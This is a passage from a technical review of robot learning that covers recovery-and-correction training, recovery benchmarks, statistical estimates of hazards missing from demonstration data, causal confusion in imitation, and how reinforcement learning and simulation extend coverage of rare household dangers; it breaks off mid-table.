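In an ordinary takeover, the operator usually continues the task from wherever the policy got stuck. If a clothes hanger has missed the collar of a shirt, the operator works it in from that awkward position. The policy then has to learn a new and delicate movement from a situation with little other training data. Under RaC, the operator first moves the hanger back to a position that was common in the original demonstrations, then tries the collar again. Hu and colleagues call the retreat "recovery" and the new attempt "correction",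 and require both in every takeover.

They also require the operator to end the run once the correction has finished the current part of the task. Otherwise, the robot would start the next part from a situation the person had helped create. The policy might never reach that situation alone, so time spent recording it would be less useful.

Retreating to a starting position is usually easier to learn than completing the task. To hang a shirt, a robot can start with the shirt on the table and the hanger almost anywhere above it, but few positions put the hanger inside the collar. A policy therefore needs relatively few examples to learn to retreat, and each retreat lets it try again.

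The operator holds a virtual-reality controller, presses a side button to take over when a failure looks imminent, and releases it to return control to the policy. A heat map on the operator's screen shows where the grippers spent their time in the first round of demonstrations, so the operator can see where to retreat to. The software then trains the policy on the full demonstrations, the takeovers and any runs that the policy completed without help. It leaves out the policy's own actions before a takeover so that the policy doesn't learn to repeat the mistake. The policy uses action chunking, predicting one second of movement and carrying out half of it before taking a new observation.

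Hu and colleagues tested RaC on a robot with two arms and three real tasks:

- **Hanging a shirt.** The robot lifts a hanger off a rack, passes it to the other gripper, works it into both sides of the collar and returns the shirt to the rack.
- **Sealing a container.** It takes a lid from a dish rack, puts it on the container, snaps down two tabs, turns the container and snaps down the other two.
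- **Packing a takeaway box.** It takes exactly one box from a stack, scoops up a burger with a spatula, puts it in the box, closes the lid and tucks in the locking tab.

Each of these tasks has at least five parts, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. On the shirt task, RaC succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials with five hours of training data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on nearly the same task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate took 89 hours. They put another system, GR-3, at about 64% with 116 hours of data, though they had to read that figure off a diagram. GR-3's robot also had to drive to the rack.

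With 60 trials, RaC's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 87%, so the results don't show that it is more reliable than ALOHA Unleashed. They suggest that it needs far less data to do about as well, though differences in the robots, operators or policies could account for part of that gap. In a cleaner comparison on their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that RaC needed at most half as much data as additional full demonstrations did. They had the resources to make that comparison only for the shirt task. RaC also outperformed HG-DAgger, and they report that its results on the other two tasks match or exceed the best known for tasks of similar difficulty.

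Tests on a simulated assembly task help explain the advantage over ordinary takeovers. When operators could intervene as they liked, they recorded about three times as much correction as recovery, and in later rounds about ten times as much. The recover-first rule kept that ratio between one and two. Ending the run after a takeover also improved results for the same amount of data.

Ordinary demonstrations contain even less recovery. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large and widely used collection of robot-arm demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found at least one recovery in 3.68% of episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%. A policy trained on such data has few examples of what to do after a fumble, though fumbles are common when robots are in use.

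They also found that the success rate and the average number of recoveries in successful runs both rose across training rounds. They compare this to language models that answer better when they reason for longer. The comparison is plausible, but the later policies had also trained on more data. A better test would be to prevent one policy from retreating and measure how much its success rate falls.

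The method works only when the error can be undone, as when an operator pulls a hanger back out of a collar. For an irreversible failure, such as spilling boiling soup, useful training data would have to show what to do shortly before it happens, and the operator would need to recognise the danger by then.

### Learning to clear an obstruction

Backing away and trying again doesn't always fix the problem. If a pencil lies across the rim of a box, the lid won't close however many times the robot retries. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two policies, one that does the task and another that repairs the scene. The recovery policy takes short instructions such as "push the stuck ring down", so it can use the same repair in several tasks.

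Much of the early practice takes place in simulation. A language model that writes and runs programs builds a simulated copy of the robot's workstation from camera recordings, then attempts the task there. When an attempt fails, the model identifies the cause, names a repair and develops a program to perform it. Successful attempts and repairs provide the first training data for the two policies.

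On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the task policy by comparing recent images with the starting scene. If something has gone wrong and the recovery policy has trained on a suitable repair, that policy takes over for a limited time. The model then checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt. If no known repair applies, or the repair fails, a person demonstrates one, and the demonstration goes into the training data with its own instruction. Between rounds, both policies train on their own successes and those of the human helpers, as in DAgger.

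The real tasks were packing a pencil box, stacking rings in order of size, and drawing and discarding mahjong tiles. Liu and colleagues ran 20 trials per task at each stage of development. On average, the base policy succeeded in 23.8% of trials, the policy after the DAgger rounds in 77.5%, and the same policy with recovery skills in 87.5%. Most of the gain came from retraining the task policy on data from actual use. The recovery skills added eight successes in 80 trials. Six of those were in the pencil and ring tasks, which makes sense because one misplaced object there blocks everything after it. However, a gain of eight could partly be chance.

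The system also needed less help over time. When the robot practised drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes are very few, though. If the robot still needed help in a third of episodes, it would have about a 6% chance of getting through seven in a row without any.

Recova can add new repairs, which the fixed set of skills in the stirring experiments could not do by itself, but it does so after a failure has occurred and the monitoring model has noticed it. This delay matters little when a pencil jams, but the first fire may do serious damage, and a repair learned afterwards would help only other households.

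### How well current policies recover

Ordinary tests seldom put a robot in difficulty, so one that rarely fails from a tidy start may still be poor at recovering. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test recovery separately in simulation. They replay the recorded actions from a run that has gone wrong, stopping at a moment after the error has set in. A policy then takes control and tries to finish the original task. The collection has 1,000 such situations in each of two simulators, including 200 per simulator reserved for testing.

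In the LIBERO simulator, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of runs from normal starts but only 48.00% from disturbed states. The vision-language-action model π0.5 was slightly worse from normal starts, at 94.17%, but better from disturbed states, at 64.40%. Someone who chose between them by their scores from normal starts would pick the one that recovers less often.

The size of these drops depends on how Li and colleagues selected the situations. When they took errors from the policies' own runs, they discarded moments from which the policy later recovered, which leaves out many of the easy recoveries a robot would make in use. Most of the LIBERO test situations (158 of 200) came instead from random disturbances they added to the policies' actions or from difficult states that people created by hand. The 48% is therefore not an estimate of how often UnifoLM would recover from its everyday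 mistakes.

The selection also removed the worst outcomes. Li and colleagues excluded irreversible damage to the task and states in which the robot could no longer interact properly. They then had four policies attempt each remaining situation five times, and kept only those in which between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. This makes sense for comparing policies, because a situation in which every policy fails doesn't show which is better. But even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a policy could deal with broken glass, spilled liquid or states that none of the four policies could handle.

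They also tested restarting π0.5 from 30 steps before the chosen moment, which raised its success from 64.4% to 74.0%. The simulator also returns the objects to their earlier state, which a real robot can't do by reversing its arm. A more practical version handed control for 30 steps to a second policy, trained on successful recoveries by other policies, and reached 71.2% success. Using a learned monitor to choose when to hand over raised this to 75.5%.

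### What repeated attempts leave behind

A policy that can back out and try again will fail less often, but the failures that remain will be different. Suppose that 95% of the scenes a robot encounters are familiar, and that each attempt in them succeeds with probability 0.6, regardless of whether earlier attempts failed. The other 5% are unfamiliar in a way that makes every attempt fail, as when a looped cord ties the power strip to the plant pot.

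After n attempts, the share of all scenes that are familiar and still unfinished is 0.95 × 0.4ⁿ. The unfamiliar share stays at 0.05.

| Attempts allowed | Familiar scenes still failing, per 1,000 scenes | Unfamiliar scenes still failing, per 1,000 scenes | Unfamiliar share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 50 | 12% |
| 3 | 61 | 50 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 99.8% |

The robot now fails in 5% of scenes, down from 43%. The number of unfamiliar failures is the same in every row, so their larger share does not mean that anything has become more dangerous. But further practice at retrying would now achieve almost nothing. To reduce failures further, an engineer would have to work on the kinds of scenes that the robot cannot handle at all.

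Repeated attempts by the same policy may not be independent, since a policy that misjudges where a handle is will often misjudge it again. In RoboTwin, the other simulator that Li and colleagues used, policies recovered from their own failures only 15% to 20% of the time, while the best alternative policy recovered from the same failures 58% to 70% of the time. Selecting for lasting failures exaggerates this contrast, but the results suggest that a second attempt by the same policy is less useful than an independent one.

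Suppose instead that each attempt has a 0.9 chance of success in half of the familiar scenes and a 0.3 chance in the other half, so the average is still 0.6. The unfamiliar share of failures still starts at 12%, but it rises to only 23% after three attempts and 79% after ten, because the robot needs more attempts to succeed in the harder familiar scenes. The share still rises as long as retrying works better in familiar scenes than in unfamiliar ones.

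The example also depends on failed attempts being harmless, which is nearly true for a hanger and a shirt. With the looped cord, each new attempt to move the power strip pulls the pot again, so ten attempts give the robot ten chances to bring it down. The policy has learned to back out and try again when a movement fails, and nothing in its training data distinguishes a strip that has slipped from the gripper from one that is tied to something heavy. Limiting the number of attempts would help here, but the robot would then give up on some familiar scenes that one more attempt would have solved.

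## Why demonstrations leave rare hazards uncovered

If a robot fails because its training data contain nothing like the scene in front of it, retries and corrections don't help. Recording more demonstrations works for any single hazard, but a home may contain thousands of different hazards, each so unlikely that even a very large set of recordings misses most of them. The way people record demonstrations also hides some hazards that are not especially rare.

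### How much a set of recordings misses

Suppose hazard i comes up with probability pᵢ per episode, where an episode is one run of a chore, and suppose the N demonstrations are a random sample of ordinary episodes. Each demonstration lacks the hazard with probability 1 − pᵢ, so all N lack it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Multiplying this by pᵢ and adding up over all hazards gives the share of future episodes in which the robot should expect a hazard that is missing from its training data:

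expected unseen share = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

In each of two imaginary kitchens, 1 episode in 100 involves a hazard. In the first kitchen, the hazard is always a pan sliding toward the edge of the stove. In the second, it is one of 1,000 different hazards, each occurring in 1 episode in 100,000.

| Demonstrations | One hazard at 1 in 100: chance that it is missing | 1,000 hazards at 1 in 100,000 each: share of hazard probability that is missing |
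|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 90% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% |

After 10,000 demonstrations, each kitchen has about 100 recordings of a hazard. In the first kitchen, all of them show the sliding pan, which is plenty to learn from. In the second, they show about 95 different hazards, nearly all of them only once, and the other 905 are missing. A robot trained in the second kitchen will meet a hazard missing from its data about once in 110 episodes, compared with once in 100 if it had no recordings at all.

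Each demonstration for ALOHA Unleashed, the shirt-hanging system, took about a minute. At that rate, collecting 100,000 demonstrations would take nearly 1,700 hours for a single chore.

A single recording is also rarely enough to teach a precaution. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies this kind of calculation to deployed machine-learning systems, so sets a minimum number of examples and treats any situation with fewer as poorly supported. If a robot needs ten recordings of each hazard, almost no hazard in the second kitchen has enough after 100,000 demonstrations. After a million, hazards with fewer than ten recordings still account for about 46% of the total hazard probability.

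For a given N, the term p(1 − p)ᴺ peaks at roughly 0.37/N, when p is about 1/N. More common hazards are probably in the recordings already, and much rarer ones add little because the robot hardly ever meets them. With K kinds of hazard, the unseen share is therefore at most about 0.37K/N. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves this limit. But if a home has a million kinds of hazard, the limit after 100,000 demonstrations is about 3.7, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1.

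Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, prove a similar result for whole policies. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, the expected shortfall of behaviour cloning is at most of order ST²/N, where S is the number of possible states, T the number of steps in the task and N the number of demonstrations. All of the shortfall comes from runs that reach a state missing from the demonstrations, because there the learner has no information about what the demonstrator would do and its choice is arbitrary.

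They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, even one that lets the robot practise for N episodes and ask the demonstrator about the states it reaches. DAgger still has an advantage when a demonstrator can quickly undo the robot's errors, but in the worst case nobody can undo them, and N practice episodes miss rare states just as N demonstrations do.

### Estimating the unseen share

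Engineers can't calculate the sum directly because they have no complete list of hazards and their probabilities. They can approximate it with the *Good–Turing estimate*, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of kinds of situation that appear exactly once in the recordings, divided by N.

A kind of hazard recorded only once was nearly missed, so if there are many such kinds, many others were probably missed. In expectation, the estimate equals Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the unseen share. In the second kitchen, about 90 kinds of hazard appear exactly once in 10,000 demonstrations, so the estimate is 90/10,000, or 0.9%, which matches the true unseen share.

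*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives a formula for the estimate's typical error. For the second kitchen, this error is about 0.1 percentage points. For the least favourable mix of probabilities, it would be about 0.8 points, nearly as large as the quantity being estimated.

An estimate of the risk from hazards missing from the demonstrations can have a small absolute error and still miss the whole risk. Suppose a kitchen's only hazard is a fire with a probability of 1 in 100,000. After 10,000 demonstrations, the fire has probably not occurred, so nothing rare appears in the recordings and the estimate is zero. The error is only 0.001 percentage points, but that is the entire risk of fire. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator can guarantee a small error relative to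 the true value without assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed.

The Good–Turing estimate also requires the recordings and the future episodes to come from the same source. Suppose a laboratory records 10,000 demonstrations with the same twenty objects on the same counter. Every kind of situation appears hundreds of times, so the estimated chance of meeting a new kind is close to zero. That estimate is correct for the next episode in the laboratory, but it doesn't apply to a stranger's kitchen, where the robot may encounter a gas stove and a toddler on the first morning.

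Even when the recordings come from the right kitchen, an operator who deletes those in which something odd happened will lower the estimate without making the kitchen any safer, because this removes many of the kinds that appeared only once. The estimate also depends on what the engineer counts as the same kind. If every pot near every edge is filed under one heading, few kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will be lower.

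### Careful demonstrators and staged hazards

Skilled demonstrators avoid danger, so their demonstrations are not the fair sample of ordinary use assumed so far. They don't fill the pot to the rim or leave the knife pointing off the counter. If this care makes each hazard ten times less likely during recording than during use, 100,000 demonstrations contain only as many hazards as 10,000 samples of ordinary use would. In the second kitchen, this raises the share of hazards missing from the demonstrations from 37% to 90%.

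Data collectors add to this lack of coverage by keeping mainly successful runs, as Sinha, Dixit and colleagues note. A collection effort can also reward volume over quality, which would discourage people from spending an afternoon setting up a single accident.

Staging hazards takes far fewer episodes than waiting for them to occur. For a hazard that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 episodes, a team would need 3 million episodes on average to get 30 recordings, but only 30 if it staged the hazard. Recording all 1,000 hazards in the second kitchen 30 times each would take 2,500 hours at five minutes per recording, which about 16 people could complete in a month.

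Staging hazards to record demonstrations can injure people. If one staged recording in 1,000 injured a person, 30,000 recordings would injure about 30 people. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues point out that teaching robots to behave safely in danger may require putting people and robots in harm's way, and they consider this trade-off largely unexplored. Props such as a disconnected power strip remove much of the danger, but they can also change what the robot learns. A demonstrator who carries cold water in place of boiling soup may move faster and pass closer to people than is safe with soup, and the policy will copy those movements.

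Staging a hazard under supervision could well prevent more injuries than it causes. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 chores, a fleet of 10,000 robots that each do ten chores a day would meet it about once a day, in homes where nobody is watching for it. Thirty staged exposures would match the number the fleet meets in a month, and the people at risk would be volunteers with a hand on the stop button.

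All of this requires a list of hazards, and *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) describes a systematic way to build one. The engineer lists everything worth protecting, then the ways each thing could be exposed to harm, then the chains of events that could lead to harm. Simulated scenes of those events provide training data. The aim is to train models "within a formally declared universe of potential harm".

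In their own example, a humanoid robot puts cans on tables in a kindergarten. The list of dangers includes a falling can, spilled liquid and a child who suddenly reaches out, but the worked scenario covers only the falling can. A can is labeled safe in the training data if it is more than 10 cm from the edge. A can of hot liquid 12 cm from the edge would therefore be labeled safe even if a child were already reaching for it.

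Software can help people remember the dangers they know about. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) uses a language model to suggest risky conditions for testing pedestrian detection in self-driving cars, on the grounds that human planners easily overlook obvious ones. Choosing test images by these risks uncovered critical failures at a rate of 98.5%, compared with 34.0% for random sampling. But the method selects from existing images, so it can't supply a hazard that nobody has photographed.

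### Precautions whose purpose the recording does not show

When a demonstrator moves a power strip before watering a plant, no water reaches the strip and nobody gets a shock. The recording would look the same if the demonstrator had moved the strip only to tidy the table. To show that the demonstrator moved it to prevent a shock, the data would have to include a run in which someone left the strip there and watered the plant anyway.

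The learner therefore has to infer which features of the scene matter, and several answers may fit the recordings equally well. Suppose every recorded power strip is white and lies to the left of the plant, and nothing is near the plant in the other recordings. Policy A moves any electrical device that is within range of the water. Policy B moves any white object that is to the left of the plant.

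| Situation | In the recordings? | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White power strip on the left | Yes | Moves the strip, then waters | Moves the strip, then waters |
| Nothing near the plant | Yes | Waters | Waters |
| Black extension lead on the right | No | Moves the lead, then waters | Waters and wets the lead |
| White napkin box on the left | No | Waters | Moves the box, then waters |
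| White strip on the left, cord looped around the pot | No | Pulls the pot down | Pulls the pot down |

Both policies have zero error on the training data, so another 10,000 recordings of the same two situations would not distinguish between the policies. That would take a handful of recordings with a black lead on the right. The last row shows a different problem, because even the rule a person would call correct leads to an accident there.

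*Causal confusion* means mistakenly basing an action on something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's real reason for acting. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from recordings in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot can learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl and still succeed in every training case.

The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road it brakes badly, because the light only comes on after braking starts. A policy trained with the dashboard hidden has to brake in response to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

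De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding a record of the previous action to the inputs in several simulated tasks and video games. The policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In the game Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better on recordings held back from training and still scored worse when they played. The same reversal appears in driving results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from Wang and colleagues:

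| | Policy with the car's past path | Policy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Human interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the other driving measures support the same conclusion. Choosing the policy with the lower error on recordings would mean choosing the worse driver.

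*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the tendency to repeat the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion. The habit is easy to learn because if a demonstrator changes action at only one step in 50, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time. A precaution usually begins with a change, such as stopping the pour when a hand appears, so this policy fails when the precaution is needed. None of these experiments tested precautions against rare hazards, but the learner has even less evidence for those, since there are fewer examples in which the real reason for an action appears without the cues that usually accompany it, or the cues appear without the reason.

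As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act according to any set of features the demonstrator might be responding to. A scene with n features has 2ⁿ such sets, so ten features give 1,024 candidates. The researchers then narrow these down either by asking the expert about situations in which the candidates disagree most, or by running the candidates and comparing their rewards.

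Asking the expert would work well for Policies A and B, as long as a black extension lead appears during practice. Comparing rewards is harder to accept here, because the robot would have to cause an accident by wetting a live lead before the reward for Policy B dropped and showed that it was the wrong policy.

Other remedies direct the policy's attention. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the demonstrator was looking, so a glance at the power strip could show that the strip matters more than the tablecloth. Engineers can also remove misleading inputs, as with the dashboard. But *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies shortcuts in vision-language-action models, notes that another task may need an input that has been permanently removed.

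### Ordinary things in dangerous combinations

A robot may have handled bleach and ammonia hundreds of times each without harm, but mixing them produces toxic gas. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues use this example because anyone who gives a robot an ordinary instruction like "clean the kitchen" is also implicitly asking it not to mix the two.

The number of possible combinations of objects soon exceeds the number that can be recorded. With 200 household objects there are 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three, even before counting the ways they can be arranged. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but the exceptions aren't marked in the recordings. Accidents that depend on several circumstances at once are also rare. If an accident needs three independent circumstances, each present in 1 episode in 50, it will happen in 1 episode in 125,000. A few thousand demonstrations would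 include many examples of each circumstance, but almost certainly none of all three together.

The parts of a dangerous combination can also occur at different times. A robot might hang a damp towel on the oven handle in the afternoon and light the burner above it in the evening, even if it has good demonstrations of both chores. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that carry out long tasks, describes such risks as delayed and compositional. A robot can look competent at each step while danger builds up. Demonstrations are convenient for training when they are cut into short single chores, but none of them would then contain the towel and the burner together.

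Odinokov and Yavorskiy extend the point to groups of robots. Robots in a warehouse may each move correctly and still block one another. Demonstrations with one robot at a time cannot include these blockages either.

### Whether imitators have worse bad runs

If imitation copies common behaviour well and rare behaviour badly, the gap between imitator and expert should be larger on their worst runs than on their average runs. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) looked for this pattern in five simulated tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run. They trained their imitators with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a policy practises in the simulator and learns to act so much like the expert that a second network can't tell the two apart.

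The imitator and the expert were compared on their average score in the worst tenth of their runs, a measure from finance called *conditional value at risk*. The imitator did worse than the expert in four of the five tasks. In the humanoid task, the expert averaged 4,591 points in its worst tenth of runs and the imitator averaged 1,299. In the fifth task, a walking figure, the imitator's worst runs were better than the expert's. Each comparison used 50 runs, so the worst tenth is five runs.

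A gap like this doesn't by itself show a heavier tail, because a policy that is worse overall also has worse bad runs. Santara and colleagues have more direct evidence for two of the tasks, where plots of 250 runs show that the imitator has more runs far worse than its own average.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same GAIL software and did not find such bad tails in the original tasks. They weren't surprised, because in those simulations the policy itself was the only source of randomness. They then added noise to four tasks and measured the worst 30% of runs. Subtracting the expert's costs from the imitator's separates a bad tail from a bad average:

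| Task with added noise | Imitator's extra cost, average run | Imitator's extra cost, worst 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 37 | 185 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 745 | 1,094 |
| Hopping on one leg | 668 | 677 |
| Walking on two legs | 1,109 | 1,099 |

The worst runs account for most of the difference with the pole, somewhat more than their share with the pendulum, and no more than their share in hopping and walking. This may be because Lacotte and colleagues used experts trained to keep their bad runs mild for the pole and the pendulum, but experts trained only for average performance for hopping and walking. The imitator with the pole came close to the expert's average but lost much of the expert's caution. However, the kind of noise also differed between the two pairs of tasks, so the experts' training may not be the reason.

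Lacotte and colleagues also prove that an imitator can match the expert closely on average and still differ greatly in the worst runs. If the imitator's overall behaviour differs from the expert's by δ, on a suitable measure of distance, the gap in the worst fraction α of runs can be at least δ/α. For the worst 1% of runs, this is a hundred times the overall difference, because a fault that occurs only in those runs has a hundredth of the effect on the average.

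These tasks contain no kitchens, hazards or bystanders, and GAIL is not behaviour cloning, so the results support the general concern but don't measure it for household robots. *RAIL* penalised the worst runs during training, which raised the humanoid's score on its worst tenth of runs to 4,640 points. However, training can only penalise bad runs that the policy produces, and a hazard that comes up once in 100,000 episodes would hardly ever appear among them.

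### When a general rule covers unseen hazards

People can apply a general safety rule to objects they haven't learned about individually. Someone who knows to keep water away from electricity can deal with an unfamiliar extension lead, and a policy with the same rule could too. If so, counting hazards one by one overstates how much the demonstrations leave uncovered.

The exaggeration can be large. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 hazards in the second kitchen belong to 16 families of 50, and that one precaution works for every hazard in a family. The probability of encountering a given family is then 1 in 2,000 per episode, and the chance that it never appears in 10,000 demonstrations is only 0.7%. If one example is enough to learn the precaution, the missing share of the hazard probability falls from 90% to about 19%, nearly all of it from the 200 hazards that belong to no family. These numbers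 are invented, and the strength of the objection depends on how real hazards divide into families.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) makes a similar distinction. Its "known unknowns" are cases missing from the data but similar enough to recorded ones that the right answer follows automatically. All other missing cases are "unknown unknowns". A slightly darkened photograph of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, so engineers can produce many known unknowns from one example.

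A robot will probably apply a learned precaution to an unseen hazard if its policy can sense what makes the situation dangerous and its training data varied that feature separately from the features that usually accompany it. Slowing down near an edge is likely to carry over because the cameras can see the edge, and demonstrators work near edges of many heights, colours and materials, so little else predicts when they slow down. Moving power strips is unlikely to carry over if every recorded strip is white and on the left. *When Listening Becomes Easier* argues that more data help prevent shortcuts only if they add the variation that matters. It also cites studies in which a vision-language-action model's instructions had little influence when the scene's appearance was enough to determine the action. Such a model may be blending memorised movements that fit what it sees, without following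 any general rule.

The learned precaution must also suit the new situation, and it doesn't for the strip with the looped cord. A robot could recognise danger in every unfamiliar kitchen and still do harm where that precaution is wrong.

Generalisation is therefore a good reason to expect fewer accidents than the hazard count suggests, especially for simple physical precautions such as slowing down or keeping a distance, but it is a weaker reason to call a particular robot safe. Abrecht and colleagues want developers of self-driving cars to argue explicitly that unknown situations add little to the remaining risk. For the household robot, developers would have to show that hazards outside the families are few or mild. They can't show this with a low training error, because Policies A and B both have zero training error.

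## How far reinforcement learning, simulation and pretrained knowledge extend coverage

Besides learning from demonstrations, robots can practise a chore and learn from the results, train safely in simulated kitchens, or start from a model trained on written accounts of household accidents. Robots in a fleet can also share what they learn. An optimist can therefore argue that these methods could prepare robots for rare hazards even though imitation alone can't. Many adults who have never seen a burning pan of oil know not to throw water on it, which offers some support for this view.

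In experiments, practice and simulation reduce failures, often by a lot. But most of these experiments tested situations that were rare in training, or new versions of failures engineers had already seen. There is much less evidence about hazards absent from training.

### Learning from consequences

Behaviour cloning gives a policy examples to copy, while reinforcement learning scores the results of its actions. The score still applies in situations that no demonstrator recorded, so the robot can learn what to do there. Practice can also correct a misunderstood precaution. A robot that moves white objects away from water, instead of electrical ones, will eventually wet a black extension lead and lose points. In simulation, it can make this mistake without harming anyone.

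An early large test came from self-driving cars. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained driving policies for Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. They cut the recordings into ten-second segments and ranked these by difficulty, using a classifier that predicted whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss in the same situation. They then compared two policies trained only by imitation, one trained only by reinforcement learning, and one trained with both. The reward penalized the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge.

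The policies in this table trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. Failure means colliding or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered as a share of the human driver's.

| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
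| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Behaviour cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the better imitator. Over all segments it did no better, and it covered less distance, so some of its safety may come from moving more cautiously.

The choice of training data mattered about as much as the reward. The better imitator failed on 7.28% of the hardest 1% of segments when it was trained on the full set. Training it on only the hardest tenth cut those failures by 42%, without any reward for safety. This suggests that engineers who already have recordings of difficult situations can gain a lot by giving those recordings more weight in training.

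The difficult situations were infrequent in training, but the hardest 1% alone supplied 40,000 training segments. Lu and colleagues used difficulty as a stand-in for rarity because a whole scenario's unfamiliarity is hard to measure directly. Their results are good evidence that rewards help where demonstrations are scarce, but they don't show what the car would do in a situation with no training segments.

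The reward also covered only the dangers its designers wrote into it. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the better imitator by type. In seven of the combined policy's failures, but none of the imitator's, the car moved into the wrong lane or merged badly before the collision. The reward contained no penalty for breaking traffic rules. In another 15 of the combined policy's failures, a different vehicle hit the car, partly because the simulated traffic replayed recorded movements and could not react, so some of those collisions might not happen on a real road.

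### Practising on real robots

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied reinforcement learning to real robots at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops vision-language-action models. Their robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. Each round of practice had three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
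2. A second network, called a *value function*, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. It learns to give a very low value to attempts that end in failure.
3. The software labels each action as good or bad, depending on how the attempt then went compared with the prediction. The policy retrains on all the actions together with their labels. When the robot works, the policy always receives the "good" label, so it favours the kind of action that went well.

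The value function can trace a failure back to an earlier cause. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket for ground coffee, incorrectly and later struggles to insert it. A good value function drops at the bad grasp. A robot could learn some precautions, such as grasping the portafilter correctly, without a demonstrator showing why they matter, as long as it sometimes fails when it skips them.

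On the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, practice roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues also trained the robot to stop folding T-shirts with the collar facing down. They started every practice run with the shirt in a position that often led to this mistake. After 1,200 runs, with no new demonstrations or corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

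The tests covered tasks the robots had practised, so the failures that became less frequent were ones that had been common in training. The collar mistake was especially common because the researchers staged it in every run.

Practice by itself doesn't expose a robot to rare hazards any faster than ordinary use does. The box-assembly robots made 1,920 practice attempts over two rounds. With the same amount of practice in the imaginary kitchen, where each of 1,000 hazards occurs in 1 episode in 100,000, a robot would meet about 19 hazards, nearly all of them once, and would have about a 2% chance of meeting any particular one. The box-assembly robots also explored little, because they relied on small random variations in the policy and on human help to find new solutions. Limited exploration is sensible around boiling water, but it keeps practice close to what the robot already does.

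The reward also did not distinguish failures by severity. It subtracted one point for each time step and the same large penalty for any failure. For espresso, running out of time and spilling the coffee both counted as failures, although only the spill could scald someone. If the robot swung a hot cup past a person's face and still served it on time, the attempt would count as a success unless the human raters objected. Larger penalties for dangerous outcomes would help only if those outcomes occurred during training, which is also a limit of *RAIL*.

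### Simulating variations on a failure

Simulation is the natural place to practise dangerous situations because no one can be injured. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to turn one real failure into many training examples.

Their robot plans with a model that predicts how a skill, such as pushing or picking up, will change the relations between objects. For example, the model might predict that a cup will end up inside a box. After each skill, the robot checks whether the prediction came true. If it didn't, software rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the action there. If the simulation reproduces the failure, it can also generate useful variations on it.

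The software then creates 20 new scenes that keep the relations from the original failure but change the objects' positions. It chooses actions whose results the model predicts with the least certainty. The simulator computes what happens in each scene, and the model trains on the results.

Huang and colleagues started with a model trained on 40,000 simulated skill executions and tested it on organising a table. Each version had 300 simulated trials.

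| Change to the original system | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 20 more ordinary training examples | 13% |
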